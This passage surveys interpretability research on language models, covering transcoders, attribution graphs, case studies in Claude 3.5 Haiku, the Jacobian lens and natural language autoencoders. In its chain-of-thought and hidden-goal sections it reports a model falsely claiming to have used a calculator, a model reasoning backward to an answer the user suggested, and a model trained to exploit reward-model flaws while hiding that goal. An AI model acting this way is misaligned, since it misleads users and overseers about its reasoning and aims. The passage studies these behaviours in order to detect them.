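Here $i$ is the position that attends and $j$ is the position it attends to. With 100 active latents at each position, the score has 10,000 terms, so the researchers sort them by size. They also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

That second calculation is impractical with transcoders, because an edge that spans many layers can pass through an enormous number of different chains of heads. Kamath and colleagues instead used an SAE on the residual stream at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer. This loses the main advantage of transcoders, since effects through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study.

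In the "Aunt Sally" example, the researchers found that one set of heads marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-or-uncle latents from the keys of 3–10% of the model's heads, the model predicted common names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

For a question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant attention heads attended to tokens with active latents that mark a correct answer, and these latents were active on "1945". The researchers couldn't fully explain how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the earlier steps.

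This method explains individual scores better than it explains the attention pattern as a whole. The softmax weighs each position's score against the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored poorly. Kamath and colleagues can list the scores for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the important negative ones. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the space in which queries and keys interact into interpretable parts with a few dimensions each. A head attends strongly when the query and the key match in one of these parts.

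### The right output by the wrong method

Olah showed with a toy example that a transcoder can learn a method that the model doesn't use. The original layer computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately, using two ReLU neurons per number. A transcoder trained on this layer normally finds the same solution. Olah then made one particular input, with a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else, appear 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a latent that detects this input and produces the whole answer.

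The sparsity penalty favours memorisation because the memorised answer needs only one active latent for the repeated input, while the method that matches the original layer needs three. Both produce the correct output, so the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish them. But the original layer handles this input like any other, and the two methods may give different results on unfamiliar inputs.

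One way to detect the difference is to examine how the output responds to small changes in the input. In the original layer, the first output depends only on the first input. With the memorising latent, it depends on all three. Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians (the matrices that record these responses):

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{transcoder}}\|^2$$

This removed the memorising latent but left some others slightly distorted. Olah presented the results as very preliminary, and didn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds noise to the Jacobian.

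Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps of a model's computation, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrated with a small logic network. The network's first layer computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and whether $c$ differs from $d$, and its second layer computes whether both are true. The transcoder reproduced the outputs of both layers directly from the inputs, so the resulting circuit had one step instead of two.

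The loss function encourages such shortcuts. Once a latent is active in an early layer, having it write to later layers as well adds little to the sparsity penalty. If it writes equally strongly to four layers instead of one, the joined decoder vector is only twice as long, and the tanh reduces the added penalty further. Activating new latents in the later layers would usually increase the penalty more.

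The evidence from real language models is weaker, because nobody knows their true circuits. But Ameisen and colleagues had already seen a possible case. In the per-layer graph for Copenhagen, latents for the city and for Denmark strengthened each other over several layers, and this did not appear in the cross-layer graph. If the original model does work this way, the cross-layer graph is shorter and easier to read but less faithful. A short path in a cross-layer graph is therefore weak evidence that the model takes only a few steps, which matters most to researchers who want to know whether a model reasons in stages or has memorised the answer.

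### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. In their part of a joint report on the website Neuronpedia, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen compare it to a record of one run of a program. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model does addition in general.

Transcoders seem to offer a way around this, because the direct connection between two latents doesn't depend on the prompt. For a cross-layer transcoder, this "virtual weight" is

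$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t ,$$

with the sum again covering the layers between the two latents. In principle, researchers could read the model's general methods from these weights. In practice, when Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest weights for a latent that promotes the names of games, many of the connected latents had no clear relation to games.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, attribute this to superposition. Suppose a network has to store three features in two dimensions and copy each one to its own output. If the features' directions are 120 degrees apart, the virtual weights between features and outputs are

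$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Only the three 1s do the intended job. The other six numbers are interference weights, which exist because the directions aren't perpendicular. They affect the outputs, but training didn't produce them for a purpose.

Olah and colleagues trained a network with 100 features in 20 dimensions twice, from different starting points. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a more complicated toy model, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights wouldn't separate the two kinds.

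One remedy is to give more weight to connections between latents that are often active together. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the list for the games latent much easier to interpret. However, this weighting can hide inhibition, because if one latent always suppresses another, the two are never active together and an important connection looks unused.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) measured interference in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They expanded the model into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. After the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output promotes "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight worsens any prediction it affects.

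Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by their effect on the model's predictions. Removing the 70% with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. But the remaining 15% of the 331 million weights is still about 50 million, far more than the original model has parameters. In a random sample, nearly half the weights were helpful on average, though most only slightly. The researchers concluded that filtering alone wouldn't produce a readable model and that they probably needed better units than their latents. Flaws in the transcoder may be partly responsible, since several of its latents were polysemantic.

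### Replications on open models

Other groups have rebuilt the method for models that anyone can download. The Circuit Tracer library supports Gemma-2-2B, a small Llama model and Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released a separate version. According to the joint report, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. The replications reproduced many of the original findings, and their graphs generally made sense, though some nodes were uninterpretable and some steps were missing. The behaviours were often less interesting than those in Claude 3.5 Haiku because the models were smaller.

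The report also compared designs on GPT-2. Cross-layer transcoders had better replacement scores than per-layer ones even with the same number of parameters, though the gap wasn't dramatic. Imitating the model more closely didn't always improve the graphs. In one experiment, the researchers trained per-layer transcoders further so that the full replacement model's predictions would better match GPT-2's. The difference between the two models' predictions, measured by KL divergence, fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

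The interpretability company Goodfire tested whether the method would recover a circuit that researchers had worked out by hand. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* describes a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, about 79 of which are active per token. The transcoder reached 59% token accuracy, close to the 50% that Ameisen and colleagues reported, but the two figures are only roughly comparable unless both tests used equally difficult tokens.

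In the graph for this sentence, Goodfire did find latents that promote larger numbers, without the laborious experiments that Hanna and colleagues had needed. It also found an unexpected latent that promotes even numbers after odd ones. This latent is also active before the second half of pairs like "pros and cons", so it may represent contrast more generally.

This circuit only partly matched the earlier one. The neurons that Hanna and colleagues found adjust to the starting year, but some of the most influential latents barely did. One promoted 62 as an end year even when the war began in 1790. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 1711. A third promoted small numbers, which seems wrong for the task. Goodfire chose the latents using a single prompt and thought combining several might give a cleaner circuit.

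Very narrow latents may also be a product of the method. In the joint report, Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen write that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in a model's activations, because they are trained to produce accurate and sparse outputs but not to preserve the relationships between inputs. Evidence suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by rotation. Attribution graphs for addition instead show latents that each cover particular combinations of numbers, like entries in a table. Such a table can give the right answer for every sum in the test without showing the single rule that connects them.

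## What has tracing shown about how models reach their answers?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study ten kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, from naming a state capital to writing a rhyming couplet. The graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successful examples. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), reports that it took people a few hours to understand the circuits behind even a short prompt.

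A case chosen in this way can show that a mechanism exists and affects the answer to one prompt, but not how often the model uses it, because the model may work differently on prompts where the method failed. It also can't rule out other contributions, since error terms and pruning hide part of the computation.

The tests still provide some evidence. The researchers labelled and grouped the latents before running their interventions, so they couldn't choose groups to fit the results. They put most weight on changes in the model's output, because their method guarantees some of the effects on intermediate latents.

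### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku gives a probability of 98% to "Austin" as the completion of "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate a group of latents for Texas, while latents for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Both groups raise the logit of "Austin". The Dallas latents also have a direct edge to latents that promote "Austin". The model therefore seems to work out the answer in two steps while also using a memorised association between the two cities.

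To test the graph, the researchers clamped one group of latents at a time to −2 times its normal activation. When they did this to the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, and the model's top answers were the capitals of other states, Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). When they inhibited the group that promotes capitals, the model gave completions that weren't capitals.

They then inhibited the Texas latents and activated latents for another place, which they had found by tracing a similar prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

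| Place swapped in | City in the similar prompt | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The swaps are strong evidence for the second step. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, and a memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce "Sacramento", so later parts of the model must be able to use information about the state. Swaps to places that aren't US states needed four times the strength, perhaps because the latents for those places fit less naturally into a circuit for states.

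It is less clear how much each route contributes to the normal answer. The Texas group is also a rough unit. The researchers grouped latents for different contexts, including one for Texas law and government, because they seemed to play the same role on this prompt.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, note that graphs for this kind of question in Gemma-2-2B look much like those in Claude. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a method that groups latents by how they respond to a set of test prompts. On two circuits for capitals, it reports an average completeness score of 0.83 but a replacement score of only 0.53. Nearly half of the influence on the answer therefore didn't trace back to the prompt through the latents in the simplified graphs.

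### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word of the line, and Anthropic reports that they had set out to show that it didn't plan ahead.

The graph suggested that the model represents possible rhymes before it begins the second line. On the newline token, latents for the sound at the end of "grab it" activate latents for "rabbit" and "habit", which later promote "rabbit" at the end of the line. These seem to be ordinary latents for the two words, not ones specialized for planning.

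In the first tests, the researchers kept the second line fixed up to "starving" and changed latents only at the newline. The model normally gave "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" latents raised "habit" to 95%. When the researchers suppressed the latents for the rhyming sound, the top answers were "jaguar" and "cobra", which fit the meaning but don't rhyme. Steering towards another word, "green", worked only at the newline.

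This shows that the latents affect the last word, but not that the model chooses earlier words to lead up to it. The researchers therefore traced the word "like" too, and found that the "rabbit" latents promote latents for comparisons. When they suppressed the "rabbit" latents after "His hunger was", the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", changing the earlier words to suit the new ending.

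To test this more widely, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This is weaker evidence that the model prepares for the final word. One resulting line, "who tried to be helpful and green", would work about as well with many other adjectives.

The interventions were also large, typically 10 to 15 times a latent's highest normal activation. The researchers found latents for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed such latents in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

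### Planning in smaller models

Hanna and Ameisen tested for planning more systematically in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted an internal representation of a later word as planning only if it caused the model to produce both that word (forward planning) and earlier words that lead up to it (backward planning). Predicting the later word from the activations with a probe isn't enough. For example, if a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict its future tokens even though the task doesn't require a plan.

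Their simplest task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural answer is "an accountant", so the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its graphs contained latents for "accountant" that activated latents promoting "an".

Setting these planning latents to zero made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying them by five made the models much better at it on examples they had got wrong, while multiplying random latents didn't help. Neither change made much difference when the right answer was "a", which is the more common word and probably the default.

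The planning latents, such as those for "accountant", work largely through other latents. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" latents promote "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. When they held all the other latents fixed, the effects became much weaker. Claude seems to plan in a similar way. In the LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's announcement, one of the researchers described an unpublished example in which Claude represents "astronomer" before choosing "An".

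Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time. Latents for the rhyming sound are active at the end of the first line, and the model attends back to them near the end of the second line to pick a word. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced these latents with ones for a different sound, the larger models produced the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time. However, the new second lines led up to that rhyme no better than the original lines did.

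These models therefore plan forward but show little sign of planning backward, which is close to what Lindsey and colleagues had expected of Claude. In a minority of couplets, the largest model had latents for a specific word a few tokens before writing it, such as "night" before "in the night". Claude 3.5 Haiku may do better because it is more capable, but the difference could also come from the two studies' different transcoders and tests.

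### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two parallel paths. On one, latents for approximate values lead to a latent for adding a number near 36 to one near 60, which leads to latents for sums near 92. On the other, latents for the last digits lead to a latent for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which leads to latents for sums ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues compare the two addition latents to entries in a lookup table.

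Together, the two paths determine the answer. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the approximate path only has to be within 5 of the right sum. The only number ending in 5 this close to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same approximate and last-digit latents as before. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating human explanations, but learned to add through a separate process during training. The model gave this explanation after it had answered, so the example doesn't test reasoning that a model writes out before answering.

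The last-digit latent is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. The journal began around 1960, so the year is 1959 plus the volume number, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the latent with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same step in different settings.

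In "(4 + 5) * 3", where the sum is only one step, the addition latents promote "9" as the answer but also activate latents that use 9 as an intermediate result. Other latents respond to the type of expression and help to favour the right answer, 27.

The graphs don't show how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition. The lookup table may also be partly a product of the transcoder rather than the model's own method, since there is evidence that models add by rotating numbers along a helix. However, Nikankin and colleagues had also described arithmetic in language models as a collection of separate heuristics, based on a study of individual neurons.

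### When the model declines to answer

If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises and says it can't find a sports figure of that name. Without the chat format, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". One would expect a model trained to continue text to guess, so later training must have added something that prevents it.

In the graph, latents that are active on any chat prompt activate a group of "can't answer" latents, so declining seems to be the default. Latents for unfamiliar names increase that group's activation. If the question is about Michael Jordan, latents for him activate "known answer" latents, which suppress the "can't answer" group and allow the model to reply "Basketball".

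When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" latents on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they inhibited those latents on the Jordan prompt, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating the latents for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make it decline to answer about Jordan. The interventions that worked were much stronger than the latents' normal activations, so the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

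The circuit also suggests how some made-up answers arise. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, who co-wrote the study, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. Several "known answer" latents were weakly active for Karpathy and inactive for Batson. Inhibiting them on the Karpathy prompt eventually made the model decline to name a paper.

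On this account, recognising a name can suppress the default even if the model doesn't have the information requested. This fits the Karpathy example well, but that is one case of one kind of error. The researchers don't know how the model normally determines whether it has an answer, or how closely that process is connected to retrieving the answer.

### Shared concepts in three languages

The researchers also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 latents they classed as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages. Other latents tracked the language of the prompt and helped select the word for "large" in that language.

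The researchers could change each part separately. Replacing the latents for opposites with latents for synonyms made the model give a synonym of "small" in the right language, even though the synonym latents came from an English prompt. Replacing the latents for "small" with latents for "hot" made it give the opposite of "hot" in each language. Replacing the language latents changed the language of the answer.

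However, multilingual latents have stronger direct connections to English words, so English seems to be the default output. Only 10 of the 27 latents also appeared in the simplified graphs for all three prompts, so the circuits overlap less than the activations do.

The original graphs couldn't show why "small" led to "large", because that step depended on which tokens the attention heads attended to. Kamath and colleagues later traced the step to a limited set of heads whose queries contained latents for opposites. When they inhibited those latents on the French prompt, the model began to predict words similar in meaning to "small", such as "faible".

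### Medical questions and harmful requests

In one medical example, researchers described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and mildly raised liver enzymes, and had the model name another symptom a doctor should ask about. Its top answer was visual disturbances, a warning sign of preeclampsia. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but latents for it were active and promoted the answer. Inhibiting them changed the top answer to decreased appetite, which fits a bile duct or gallbladder disorder. Latents for such disorders had also been active on the original prompt.

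In a less typical case, a man had breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, which could help separate two possible heart conditions. Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions or just chosen a symptom associated with both.

They also found signs of how the model represents harmful requests. Latents for particular dangers, which mostly fire on ordinary text, feed into more general latents that fire when a user asks for something harmful, and these activate refusal latents. The researchers suggest that the model learned about individual dangers from ordinary text and connected them to refusal in later training. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text contained very few refusal latents, which supports this explanation.

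### Written reasoning and a hidden goal

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. The researchers compared an easy problem that required the square root of 0.64 with a hard one that required the cosine of 23,423. On the easy problem, the graph showed the model finding the square root of 64, as its written steps implied.

On the hard problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but the method could have missed one. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get a cosine of 0.8, which it then multiplied by 5 in the next step. Inhibiting the latents for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely.

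The researchers also tested this without changing any latents, by suggesting different answers to the model. On the hard problem, the written reasoning consistently ended at the suggested answer, but on the easy problem the model always got the square root right, whatever the suggestion. Their graphs didn't show why the model used the suggestion at all, because that again depended on attention.

The last case study involved a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The model had also learned not to reveal this goal. One latent that represented the flaws was active on all 100 short prompts in chat format but on only one of the same 100 without that format, so the model represented the flaws even in conversations unrelated to them.

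One of the supposed flaws was a preference for poems that end with an extra verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues never directly trained the model to add such verses, but it often did so anyway. Inhibiting the latents for the flaws cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. These latents mattered less for recommending chocolate in recipes, a habit the model learned directly in training. Ordinary cooking latents had most of the influence on those recommendations, so training had also created a direct route to the behaviour. The researchers already knew the hidden goal, which made these latents easier to find than they would be in a real audit.

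### Counting towards the end of a line

Some tasks are easier to explain with geometry than with a list of latents. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026; first published October 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in text of a fixed width. Suppose each line can hold 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, so "aluminum" and its full stop won't fit, and the model predicts a newline. If the text instead said atomic number 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits.

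To predict where a line break falls in fixed-width text, the model has to count the characters in the current line, infer the maximum width from earlier lines, and compare the space left with the length of the next word. This is hard because tokens don't come with character counts.

The researchers averaged the residual stream for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Ten latents divide the curve into overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65 characters. A standard linear probe can also predict the count accurately. Such a probe can read a position from a curve, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model stores the count along a single direction.

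A circle gives a simplified picture of why a curve is useful. Suppose the model represents a count of $i$ characters as

$$u_i = (\cos \omega i,\ \sin \omega i)$$

and represents a line width of $k$ in the same way, with $\omega$ small enough that the numbers don't wrap around. If an attention head rotates the count forward by $r$ steps, its dot product with the width is

$$\cos\big(\omega(k - i - r)\big).$$

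This is highest when exactly $r$ characters remain, whatever the line's width. If the model stored each quantity as a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product $ik$ has no peak near the end of the line.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that work much like this. In the residual stream, the directions for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. After one head's query and key matrices transform them, the similarity reaches almost 1 for widths slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends strongly to the previous newline as the end of the line approaches. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone can fail to distinguish some cases, such as 5 and 17 remaining characters.

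The model then represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Two interventions support this account. Ablating the six-dimensional subspace raised the model's loss mainly where the next token was a newline. Replacing the count in the "aluminum" example with the average activation for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

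The researchers also used their account to mislead the model. Some of the counting heads attend to the characters "@@" in records of changes to computer code. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt drew the heads' attention away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 other character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect. Changing the prompt's text is a stronger test than steering because it can't push the model into an artificial internal state.

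The geometric account is simpler than a graph of many interacting latents, but the researchers needed the latents to find it. They had made little progress with probes and patching alone, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They still don't know how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles words that span several tokens.

Later work suggests the same geometry appears only in some cases. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for it in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, using bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers. They found similar curves when the model could work out the quantity from individual tokens. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract it from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no clear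 structure. The rotation by attention heads also varied between model families. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a separate attempt to reproduce the line-breaking result, found that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts newlines.

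## Can a model's internal state be read out in words?

A dictionary of latents takes a lot of compute to train, and someone still has to interpret each latent. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two methods that turn activations directly into words. The Jacobian lens gives a ranked list of words, while a natural language autoencoder produces a few paragraphs. Neither method traces how the model computed the activation, which is what an attribution graph tries to do.

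### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens is unreliable at early layers, where models represent information differently. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this by measuring how changes at one layer affect the end of the model. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the final layer, they compute

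$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{L,s}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}} \text{ over all texts and all positions } s \ge t .$$

The derivative is a Jacobian, which here records how a small change at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer, at the same position or a later one. Averaging it over 1,000 pieces of ordinary text leaves one matrix per layer. To read an activation, the researchers multiply it by this matrix and then unembed it as usual:

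$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives the logit lens.

Averaging can change which word the lens assigns to a direction. Suppose a direction for France raises the logit of "France" by 0.2 in every context. It also raises the logit of "Paris" by 1, but only in the one context in 100 where the next word should be a capital city. In those contexts, "Paris" gets the larger increase. Averaged over all contexts, the increase is 0.2 for "France" and 0.01 for "Paris", so the lens assigns the direction the word "France".

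The tuned lens learns to predict the model's output, so it tends to skip the intermediate steps. When a prompt required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers, while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token, but on two-step questions like this one, ablating its direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as ablating either of the other lenses' directions. This suggests that the Jacobian lens is closer to what the model uses.

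In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. Some positions in the text contribute very noisy derivatives, which distort the original lens's average. The J++ lens groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also changes how gradients pass backwards through the model and filters out spurious words. The result is still one matrix per layer. In their preliminary tests, the J++ lens revealed intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

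### The J-space

The lens assigns a direction to every token in the vocabulary. Since there are more tokens than dimensions, combinations of these directions could produce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of points produced by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. An activation's J-space component is the point in this set nearest to the activation. These components account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

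The lens gives little readable content in the first third of the model, and in the last few layers it mostly shows the next token. In between, it often shows concepts that are in neither the prompt nor the output. The researchers compare these middle layers to the workspace described by global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared workspace with limited capacity that many specialised brain processes can read from. The researchers tested whether the J-space has similar functions, mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

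### Reporting and controlling its contents

When the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. Replacing the soccer direction with the rugby direction changed the answer to "Rugby". This is weak evidence by itself, because the lens is built from effects on the output.

They therefore derived a vector for each concept without using the lens, from the model's activations when asked about that concept. They split the vector into a J-space component, which held only 6–7% of its variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same size, then used each to swap one concept for another. Swapping the J-space component put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they swapped the remainder but held the concept's J-space activity at its normal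 level, the success rate fell from 5% to zero.

To test whether the model can control these representations, researchers asked it to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the lens was "orange". When they asked it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". These concepts almost never appeared when the prompt didn't refer to them. But mentioning a concept, or telling the model not to think about it, had nearly as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. Calling the concept irrelevant made it appear less. The model therefore has some control over these representations, but much of the effect comes from the words in the prompt.

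### Silent reasoning

The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers for the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the spider direction with the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the answer implied by the new concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

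Swapping the intermediate concept, "spider", took effect about 17% earlier in the model than swapping the answer, "8". The two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth if the spider direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer.

The researchers also tested whether different computations use the same direction. Swapping the direction for France with the one for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to match. Across 16 types of question, 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Country swaps worked 42 times out of 48, but swaps of number words never worked. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in a way that doesn't match its number tokens.

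Other tasks bypass the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage and was asked to name a famous author in that language, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, when the model was only wrapping text, no character counts appeared in the lens, and a swap that raised any count in the forties to the sixties didn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

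They then removed the ten most active lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. In the most extensive version of this test, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero, while multiple-choice questions and sentiment classification were nearly unaffected. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model wrote out its steps, perhaps because it could read the intermediate results from the text.

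Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that survive "automatic", but they can't yet predict which tasks these will be. A harmful behaviour that training has made routine might also bypass the J-space, so safety monitoring that relies on the J-space could miss it.

### Function, experience and training

These experiments test what the model can do with certain representations. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, but Bergmann (2026) reports in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI* that both supporters and critics often thought Anthropic was claiming that its models are conscious.

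Ablating part of the J-space made Claude's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness more detached and mechanical, but it had the same effect on Claude's descriptions of another person's feelings and on its stories. The J-space therefore seems to support language about experience in general, so this result is not evidence that the model has experiences.

The functional similarities also have different implications under different theories of consciousness. Some theories require feedback from later to earlier stages of processing, which a transformer lacks within a single pass, and others require a biological brain. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) see several close similarities to the human workspace. Their commentary isn't fully independent, because they discussed the work with one of its authors and Anthropic revised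 its report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer on the website Hugging Face, concludes that the research doesn't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space may result from how language models are trained. These models can act only by producing tokens, so it would be convenient for their internal computations to share information in a form close to words. This explanation makes the comparison with the brain less surprising, but the swap experiments still show that the model uses these directions. If it is right, models that can generate images could also develop a visual part of the workspace.

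Another of their experiments supports a close link between training and the J-space. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when interrupted during a task, then tested it without interruptions. On a test of whether it would admit to having invented a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Ablating 176 lens directions related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22. The training had therefore changed the model's behaviour even without interruptions, mostly through these directions.

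### Natural language autoencoders

The Jacobian lens can name only concepts that have a single token. It shows "blackmail" as "black", for example, and doesn't show who might blackmail whom. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use language models to write full descriptions instead.

Their method begins with two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor reads only this text and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the average squared error:

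$$L = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \text{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2\,\big]$$

AV is the verbaliser and AR is the reconstructor. As in a sparse autoencoder, the goal is to reconstruct the activation, but the information has to pass through text instead of a list of latents.

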